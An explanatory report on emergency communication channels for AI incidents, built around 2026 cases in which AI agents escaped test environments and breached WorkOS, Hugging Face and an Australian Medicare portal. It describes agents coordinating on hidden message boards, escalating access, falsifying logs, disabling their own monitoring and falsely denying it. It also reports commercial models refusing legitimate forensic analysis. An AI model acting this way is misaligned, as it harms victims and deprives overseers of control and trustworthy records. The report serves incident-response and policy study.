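# Authenticated emergency communication channels for a major AI incident

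## What would an emergency channel for an AI incident have to do?

An emergency channel is the set of people, rules, equipment and keys that let the parties to an incident reach each other quickly and reliably. Air traffic controllers, power companies and nuclear-armed states have kept such channels for decades. The companies that build advanced AI now need something similar, because their products increasingly work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Many of the companies' researchers think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of such escapes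 happened. A hacked organisation might have no contract with the developer and no telephone number for it.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm, through malfunction, misuse or action nobody authorised. Official definitions are often narrower. Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA) define a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. If a criminal hijacks an agent with planted instructions, the agencies do not count the agent's actions as a control incident, because somebody did instruct it. That distinction is useful to an investigator. It makes no difference to the first step of a company whose passwords the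 agent holds, since the company has to change them either way, and so an emergency channel has to carry both kinds of case. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 specialists, takes the wider view and includes misuse, malfunction and attacks on AI systems. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

The agencies also observe that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The organisation that knows what is happening may therefore not be the one being harmed. The developer can often see what its agents are doing, while the organisation they have entered may see only odd traffic in its records. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to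 stop the most dangerous cases early. But the victim sometimes notices first, so the agencies advise developers to open a line for reports from outsiders.

An incident is fast-moving when serious harm could follow within hours, before the responsible people could arrange an ordinary meeting. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than half a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues instead that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, and some cases support this. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a model in testing at Anthropic that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website across May and August, which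 the company disclosed in October. Nobody processed the applications, and an ordinary report was enough. But a slow incident can become a fast one. Agents may gather access for weeks, and the emergency starts when someone finds out and cannot tell what they will do next.

The parties who then have to communicate have different powers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the developer can restrict or withdraw the model, companies that rent out computing power can suspend the machines it runs on, and outside experts the developer has already vetted can help with repairs. The organisations that the agents have harmed can secure their own systems. National authorities can warn others and, where the law allows, compel action. Other governments need to be involved when the machines or victims are abroad, or when those governments might mistake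 an accident for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the September 2026 summit with China. Members of the public may need to protect themselves. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises governments to draft agreements and set up back-channels beforehand so that decision-makers, who have little time in a crisis, do not have to negotiate from scratch. Much of that groundwork is missing, and NIST lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

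### Five properties, and a telephone call to a school

Five terms recur in discussions of emergency channels, and a small example covers them all. A parent calls a school secretary to say that an uncle will collect a child at noon.

Authentication means establishing that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it. The secretary can do this by calling the parent back on the number in the school's file. Integrity is the part of authentication that rules out alteration. A note in the parent's handwriting would lack integrity if someone had changed "noon" to "ten". Authority is the sender's right to issue that kind of message. The caller may really be the child's father but lack authority because a court has given custody to the mother. Availability means that the channel works when someone needs it. For example, the telephone must ring where someone will answer it.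 Confidentiality means that only the intended people learn the content. Without it, a stranger who overheard the arrangement could arrive at five to twelve and claim to be the uncle.

Integrity, confidentiality and availability are old concerns in computer security, and all three appear in the US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident. Authority is harder for engineers to build in because it depends on law and contract. A digital signature is a code that anyone with the sender's public key can check. It can show who sent an instruction, but not whether the sender had the right to give it.

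### Four uses with different needs

A message on the channel may be an alert or an order. An alert is a message that something has happened or may happen, and does not by itself oblige anyone to act. An order directs the recipient to act and rests on a legal or contractual power to give it. Organisations would use the channel to alert one another privately, coordinate their response, issue orders, and warn the public.

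A private alert has to go out within minutes and can be based on weak evidence. If a developer wrongly warns a supplier that an agent may have one of the supplier's passwords, the supplier loses perhaps an hour changing it. The alert still needs some secrecy, because the agents or whoever controls them could use the password immediately if they learned it was about to stop working.

Coordination goes on for hours or days and needs the most secrecy, because responders exchange the addresses of compromised machines, the gaps in their defences and the timing of their next move. They can work with guesses as long as everybody labels them as such, but they must know who else is on the call.

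An order can itself cause harm. For example, a cloud provider that shuts down a customer's machines may also stop a pharmacy's stock system that runs on the same account. The sender therefore needs better evidence for an order than for an alert, and the recipient needs proof of the sender's identity and authority to give the order. Secrecy matters until the recipient has carried out the order, and someone will want a complete record of it afterwards.

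A public warning doesn't need to be kept secret, but nobody can fully retract it, so the sender should be confident about both the danger and what people should do. Speed is valuable mainly when people can act to protect themselves. If an authority announced that AI agents had interfered with medical supplies but gave no instructions, patients might well buy all the insulin in pharmacies and cause the shortage they feared.

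A single approval rule for all these messages will suit some of them badly. If lawyers and press officers must clear every message as they would a public statement, a private alert raised at night won't go out until morning. But letting any engineer on shift send anything can leave one tired person to decide on a shutdown that affects hospitals.

### How a channel fails

An emergency message can arrive late or never be sent. An impostor can send a forged, or spoofed, alert under someone else's name. An authorized sender can raise a false alarm, which is a genuine alert about a danger that does not exist. A genuine message about a real danger can also reach people who have no authority to act on it.

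An intrusion at WorkOS, a company that provides software infrastructure to developers, is a clear example of a late warning. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), which summarises the company's own bulletin, dates the first confirmed access to an internal sales tool to 25 October 2026. On 30 October the intruder retrieved records in bulk, and WorkOS noticed the unusual volume of queries and closed public access to the tool. WorkOS did not announce the cause until 6 November, after a security researcher had come forward and explained that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. If the researcher had noticed the escape on the first day, a warning then would have given WorkOS five days to act before the bulk retrieval. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds a general weakness in existing reporting rules, which do not reliably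 ensure that anyone reports such incidents.

An emergency channel must also reach someone with the authority to act. The US agencies want developers to write shutdown policies and, according to Johnson, want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. That is sensible for a decision with large consequences, but the executive may be asleep when a warning arrives at night. Many organisations that run all night solve this with a duty officer, a named person on shift who must answer the channel and may take specified first steps without asking anyone.

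Fixing one failure can make another worse. Extra identity checks stop impostors but also slow down honest senders. A lower threshold for raising the alarm brings earlier warnings but also more false ones. A duty officer with wide powers can act at once, but those powers also make the officer a better target for a forger. Authentication does not protect against honest mistakes, because a genuine sender who raises a false alarm still passes every identity check.

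### What is different when the cause is an AI system

Unlike a fire or a flood, AI agents that cause an emergency may have access to the responders' email. They can read a company's chat, write in the style of its staff, imitate a voice on the telephone, lock accounts and delete messages, and they may do some of this through access that the company itself gave them. Mimecast, a security firm, says that company-approved agents are copying credentials as they pass data between workplace tools such as Slack and Teams and other services (Gibson, 2026, *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments*). A security vendor gains from such alarm, so the claim is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it fairly describes the kind of access many agents now have.

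Better evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents coordinated for days on an unauthorized message board during the attack. The agents also tried to tamper with logs. Tampering with logs does not go as far as forging a colleague's message, but it is enough to make responders doubt records that they would normally use to check a story.

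The usual solution is an out-of-band channel, which runs on systems separate from those the incident may have compromised. This rules out a second chat account with the same login, or a telephone directory that staff can open only through the company network.

The first warning of an incident may come from an automated monitor. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to review. The US agencies caution against relying on such systems alone. A person who receives an automated alert therefore has to judge whether the monitor has made an error or been misled by the agents, while the agents keep working. Agents can take many steps in the time that people need to find one another and join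 a call, so the agencies recommend that developers decide in advance how to respond to defined situations, build the means to block or terminate agents rapidly, and automate some of the enforcement. A developer can do this inside its own systems, but it cannot automate the consent of a cloud provider or a victim.

### An invented night

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer finds at 02:00 that the company's agents, which are running at two cloud providers, hold working credentials for a firm that supplies hospitals with drugs and equipment. The engineer does not know how long the agents have had the credentials, whether they have used them, or whether they can read the developer's internal chat. The engineer must reach the following parties, directly or through the duty officer.

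| Party | What it could do | What it would need to know before acting |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's duty officer | Stop the agents, withdraw the model, wake executives | Which agents, on what evidence, and which steps the officer may take alone |
| Each of the two cloud providers | Suspend machines or accounts and preserve records | That the caller speaks for the account holder; which machines; what else depends on them; when the other provider will act |
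| The hospital supplier | Cancel the credentials, check recent orders, switch to manual deliveries | That the call is genuine; which accounts; since when; whether the agents may have changed any data |
| Hospitals that the supplier serves | Confirm deliveries by telephone, draw on reserves | Which products and dates are in doubt, and whom to call |
| The national cyber authority | Warn other likely victims, supply contacts, use legal powers | What is certain and what is a guess; who already knows; what help the developer wants |
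| Other governments | Reach companies on their territory, hold back from retaliation | Whether machines or victims are in their country; that the event looks like an accident; who is in charge of the response |
| The public | Follow specific advice about medicines or appointments | Whether there is anything to do, and from which official source to expect news |

The engineer has to coordinate the calls, because if the first cloud provider stops its machines ten minutes before the second, the agents still running have ten minutes to use the credentials or copy them elsewhere. To stop the machines at the same time, the engineer needs both providers on a call that the agents cannot hear. The supplier should cancel the credentials at the same moment or earlier, but it is the party least likely to have heard of the developer's night staff. Its own night operator will hear a stranger report an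 emergency, ask for immediate changes to the company's accounts and urge the operator to tell nobody, just as a fraudster would.

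## How are serious AI incidents communicated now?

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, with deadlines ranging from one hour to fifteen days. In the best documented incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, two companies investigated the same event separately for days.

### The reporting duties

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, places the duty on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and the law lists four kinds:

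- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a person is killed or injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

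A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act repeats these definitions almost word for word but sets a much shorter time limit of 72 hours. The law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this limit as a marked departure from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first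 state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. China's rules do not single out AI. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to whoever operates the affected network.

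| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
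| Both states, imminent danger | Frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | The same | Serious incident, by type of harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
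| China, incident reporting measures | Network operators | The cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Cyber incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for others |

The July attack on Hugging Face probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. It killed nobody, and losses of a billion dollars seem very unlikely, which leaves the clause on deception. The agents did falsify some of their records, but Wijk and colleagues found that in every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not a human. A company's lawyer could argue that this was cheating in a test. A regulator could answer that the scorer belonged to the developer, and that the test measured hacking skill and was never designed to elicit deception.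 The wording seems to me to support both readings, which makes it a poor basis for a decision that someone must make in three days.

The European code fits better because it names serious cybersecurity breaches. But The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing.

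### Do the deadlines help while an incident is still going on?

According to OpenAI's hour-by-hour technical report on the Hugging Face attack, its agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. An incident report that arrived after 24 hours, or after 15 days, would have come too late to stop that.

The reporting periods also start late. California's starts when the company discovers the incident, and New York's when it determines or reasonably believes that one has occurred, so a company that misunderstands what it is seeing does not yet face a deadline. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If both laws had applied and the event had qualified, reports would have been due to New York on 23 July and to California on 4 August, 10 and 22 days after the agents' last activity on Hugging Face's systems.

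California law requires a report to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four items. Neither law requires the report to say which organisations the agents have entered, whether the agents are still running, or whom to telephone. China's measures require more of what a responder needs, including the likely course of the incident, the steps already taken and any request for help. An operator that cannot establish everything in time may send the basic facts first, and can report through a national telephone line, 12387. China's rules therefore come closest to an emergency channel, but they keep the state informed rather than other responders, and the duty to report falls on the operator of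 the damaged network, who may not know that someone else's AI agents did the damage.

The two American laws do not require a developer to warn an organisation that its agents have harmed. The authorities may share reports with other parts of government after weighing trade secrets and security, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Everyone else gets an annual summary with the names removed. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports owed to the Legislature, says the state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's follows a year later. These reports and summaries are sensible tools for learning from past incidents, but they would not help a hospital supplier find out the same night whether its passwords are safe.

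California's and New York's legislators seem to have hoped for different things from incident reports. California's preamble states that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York copied the sentence but kept only the reference to monitoring, which more accurately describes what either law can do.

The deadlines are useful even though they are only upper limits, because a company that must report within 72 hours has a reason to build the detection and escalation that an earlier warning would also need. New York can fine a large developer up to one million dollars for a first failure and three million for later ones. It also requires every large developer operating in the state to file the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact, who answer inquiries from the state and other government bodies. This provision has received little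 attention, but it gives the state the beginning of a directory, so officials would at least know whom to call. The law doesn't require any of the contacts to answer at night, and a company whose systems an agent has entered has no right to see the list.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows how communication worked when no such law prompted it. Most of the dates come from OpenAI, and Hugging Face's announcements confirm some of them.

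In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found the message board again. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

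Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' cooperation meant. They treated the event as a security flaw and handled that part well. On 6 July, a day after the alert, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw. Security teams have practised that kind of disclosure for decades and know where to send it, but OpenAI had no equally familiar route for reporting that agents had started to organise. The tests resumed on 7 July, the agents set up a new message board the next day, and between 11 and 13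 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack and that the company did not know which model powered the agents. The company had informed the police and hired outside investigators. It advised users to replace their access tokens and gave an email address for concerns. OpenAI learned of the attack from this disclosure.

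OpenAI contacted the other company on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), summarizing a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, lists this contact under 16 July, but OpenAI's later written report gives the 17th. The two companies were talking, but neither knew that one of them was the source of the other's emergency.

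Another alert reached OpenAI's security staff at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines and read hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

The two companies discovered the connection almost by accident on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Both investigations also found the same OpenAI server name and an outside account that the agents had used. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

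Other victims found out later. In an update dated 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was still notifying service owners as it found more cases.

### A compromised chat, refused help and false records

During the incident, the agents obtained a single user's credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform on 11 July, and by the following afternoon they had credentials of every type the platform issued. OpenAI lists the platform among the services the agents accessed. For at least part of that weekend, responders could not have assumed that a chat room on the platform was private.

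The second problem was getting AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because a request full of real attack commands looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or an investigator. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

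This was an unusual authentication failure, in which the provider had no quick way to confirm that the person asking was responding to a real emergency. Hugging Face does not argue against such filters. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which also avoids sending stolen credentials to a third party. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users only after the attack. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to work around the refusal, but a company without them, such as a regional pharmacy chain, would probably have lost more than a few hours.

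Third, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs and found clear signs in at least 96 of them, roughly 7%, that the agent had falsified part of the record. All the falsifications they saw were small, and most looked like tests of the method. They expect the true share is somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some cases, and they could not rule out larger, better-hidden falsifications. The agents did not seem to be trying to alter their written reasoning.

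With a figure of 7%, the records still have some value, but a responder should not send or withdraw a warning based on a single agent's log. In an article published by SANS, a security training organisation, someone who co-wrote a practitioners' post-mortem on the incident recommends rebuilding machines from known clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence that may be invented. The same writer considers the timing of disclosure an open question.

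### The Medicare portal and a false denial

Hugging Face discovered its intruder within days, but the Australian government took much longer to learn of a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government heard of it only in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, but because of the delay, the government could not check whether the effects were minor while the traces were fresh.

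The Medicare case also shows a gap between jurisdictions. A breach of this size would fall far below the thresholds in the California and New York laws. Even if it exceeded them, the first report would go to an office in Sacramento or New York, and neither law requires anyone to notify the Australian government.

In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but said that it had no satisfying explanation. An engineer who notices a gap in the monitoring may well begin by asking the agent what happened, and a confident denial could lead the engineer to stop investigating.

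### Which delays could a better channel have shortened?

Some of the delays in 2026 occurred after someone had decided to send a warning, and others occurred because people who had the facts in front of them did not see that they were serious. A better channel can shorten only the first kind of delay.

| Period | What caused the delay | What a better channel could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 5 July | One team's sighting of the message board did not reach the leaders of a later response | A good deal, inside OpenAI, provided the team had thought the sighting worth sending |
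| 27 June | On-call staff saw the message board and let the test continue | Very little, since they had the information |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face had shut out the agents but did not know whose they were | Something, if it could have sent the traces privately to all the large developers at once |
| 17 to 20 July | The two companies were in contact without comparing evidence | Up to three days |
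| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 UTC | Responders had to work out what the alert meant before they stopped the tests | Little; a rule for stopping first would have done more |
| June to September (Medicare) | OpenAI did not tell the government | Anything from days to months, depending on when OpenAI realised what the agent had done |

The first delay did the most harm. The attack on Hugging Face came out of tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July. If the leaders of the July response had known that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet since May, they would have had strong reason to keep those tests off, and the attack might not have happened. A telephone line between companies would not have helped at that stage, because nobody at OpenAI yet believed there was anything to tell another company.

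A large research organisation sees a lot of odd behaviour from its models, and most of it comes to nothing. When the team noticed an agent leaving notes in May, the behaviour was strange but, as far as anyone could tell at the time, harmless. The same pattern appeared again on 27 June, alongside suspicious network activity. By then, a written rule requiring staff to report cooperation between isolated agents to a named senior person would have caught it.

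The three days from 17 to 20 July are the clearest case for a channel between organisations. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server name in its records by the 17th, a single exchange of technical details would have revealed the connection. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, whose attackers had been gone since the 13th, but it might have protected OpenAI, whose agents took over part of its own research network on the 19th. However, the inquiry on the 17th was an ordinary customer's question, and a company has good reason not to give such details to every worried customer in the week after a break-in. Before sharing them, Hugging Face would have needed to know that it was speaking to OpenAI's security team, that the team would keep the details confidential, and that OpenAI might have something to compare them with. Other industries have standing bodies through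 which competitors exchange such details.

### OpenAI's account, its critics and its changes

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the attack unprecedented and said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. It did not mention that staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. OpenAI disclosed those sightings in the technical report on 26 August, where it conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying summary, it said they should have.

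The five weeks in between drew much criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail about how the attack had happened, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

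OpenAI can fairly defend its speed. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, far sooner than any of the American deadlines would have required, which meant publishing before it understood everything. The critics have a stronger case that the July announcement was incomplete. Readers could reasonably conclude from it that OpenAI had caught the problem as soon as its staff saw any sign of it. Other developers, who might have had message boards of their own to look for, did not learn until August that staff had seen the signs weeks earlier. Part of the problem is that the same document had to warn other developers and serve as a public announcement, in which a company has to protect its reputation and legal position. A private technical warning to developers could have gone out on 20 July without those constraints.

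Outsiders have not fully checked OpenAI's account either. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises and studied what the agents did, but their agreed scope did not include how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. The public depends on OpenAI's word for who inside the company knew what, and when. OpenAI's account is more credible because it is unflattering in places, but it still comes from an interested party.

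OpenAI has since rewritten its procedures for such events. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which two groups of staff had seen but nobody had escalated. The new protocol names the teams that must take part in a response and specifies who may pause a run, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told, and approve a restart. Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning now page researchers and security engineers directly. OpenAI calculates that if these monitors had covered the July tests, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI tuned the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform on an unfamiliar one.

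The most significant change is a time limit. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also building a mechanism that ends a test automatically if the people paged do not respond quickly. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had moved through over a weekend, made a similar fix so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

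Nearly all of this speeds up one company's internal response. OpenAI's plan gives responders half an hour to decide about a pause. It also provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no comparable time limit for doing so.

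## How do authorised senders come to issue false alarms?

A company that acts on alerts within half an hour, as OpenAI now intends to, will sometimes act on a false alarm, and so will anyone it warns. The best records of how false alarms happen come from public and military warning systems, where official inquiries have reconstructed some of them almost minute by minute.

### A drill in Hawaii

On Saturday 13 January 2018, the state of Hawaii falsely warned its residents by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was approaching. The state had spent much of the previous year preparing for an attack from North Korea, and staff in its warning room had practised the missile checklist 26 times, according to the state's internal inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018). A drill was supposed to end with a test message that went no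 further than the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose gateway passes alerts to phone companies and broadcasters.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone companies, ran its own investigation, and *Remarks of James Wiley* (Wiley, 2018) sets out what its staff found. The night supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the 8:00 shift change, because a handover is a hard time to respond well and the day staff needed the practice. The day supervisor heard about the plan but thought the drill was only for the night staff, and so was not in position to supervise it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the warning room, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between, contrary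 to the agency's procedure, it used the wording of a real public alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill".

Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". This officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed test and live alerts together. The software displayed the same question as for a test: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and the alert went out at 8:07. Nobody else had to approve it. The rest of the room found out a minute later, when the officer's phone sounded. Phone companies and most broadcasters had relayed the message within seconds. McGinnis (2018) explained in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to the Senate, that the system gives them no discretion to question an alert.

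The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley would not say whether the officer had believed in the missile or had picked the wrong line of the menu. The FCC accepted in its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, that the belief was real. A clearer question, such as "Send a REAL missile warning to the public?", would stop somebody who had picked the wrong line by mistake, but not somebody who thought a missile was coming and meant to send the warning. Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The state dismissed the officer, which may have been justified, but a recording that contains both "exercise" and "This is not a drill" will eventually mislead someone else.

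### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency knew almost immediately that the alert was false. Its director told the governor at 8:09 and Pacific Command at 8:10. The warning room cancelled the alert at 8:12. A cancellation stops the system from sending an alert to more phones, but it does not remove the message from phones that already have it or notify anyone that the danger is over. The cancellation also should have come sooner. Oliveira found that the officer who had sent the alert sat without responding when told to cancel it, until a colleague took over the mouse.

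| Time | Minutes | What the agency did, on the FCC's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | 5 | Recognised the mistake, told the governor, the military and the police, and stopped further transmission |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | 15 | Telephoned counties and broadcasters; posted a correction on social media at 8:20 |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 | Discussed how to send a correction to phones and called FEMA |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 | Wrote the correction and sent it to phones, televisions and radios |

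The agency had no prepared message because it had never planned for a false alert. Its checklist covered a missile that missed, but had no step for telling the public that it had missed. Oliveira found that the agency's planners had already noticed the need for an "all clear" message, and that writing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay. The FCC later observed that its rules for state alert plans did not specifically require procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts, so Hawaii was probably not the only state without them.

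Staff also doubted whether they were allowed to send a correction. On the day of the false alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it had sent one "after getting authorization" from FEMA. But McAvoy and Jones (2018), in *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert*, reported FEMA's reply that Hawaii had been free to retract its own alerts since 2012. The conversation with FEMA took 45 seconds once somebody answered. The doubt about permission directly added about four minutes to the delay, and may have added more if it discouraged staff from starting sooner. But the agency lost far more time before anybody met to discuss a second alert, and again while an official wrote it.

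Overloaded telephone lines made the confusion worse. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a review that the governor ordered, found that key officials could not reach each other because the wireless networks were saturated. The agency's website crashed after receiving more than 40,000 hits in three minutes. FCC investigators, however, found no evidence that congestion had kept the agency from reaching FEMA or the local authorities, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The agency had too few people to answer the public's calls, and although its staff had access to a priority calling service, none reported using it. The overloaded lines therefore explain why so many residents could not find out what was happening, but little of the delay in sending the correction.

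### The right warning for the wrong people

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out, Los Angeles County tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the newer Kenneth Fire, but almost 10 million people across the county received it. An inquiry led by Robert Garcia, a member of Congress from the area, found that county staff had entered the correct, smaller area (Insurance Journal, 2025).

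According to the Long Beach Post, the outline of that area never reached the federal alert system, and Genasys, which supplied the alerting software, did not tell the county that it was missing. The alert then went to the whole county. Officials sent a correction within 20 minutes, about half the time Hawaii took, but another message meant for the Kenneth Fire area was also misdirected the next day. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) also criticised the warning's vague wording. Naming the neighbourhoods at risk would have shown most recipients that the warning did not apply to them.

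Nobody has fully established why the outline went missing. Garcia's report suggested that the county's consultants look further into Genasys's explanation for the error, but their review left the alert out. A county official told KNX News that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires (*L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*).

### Missiles on the screen in 1979 and 1980

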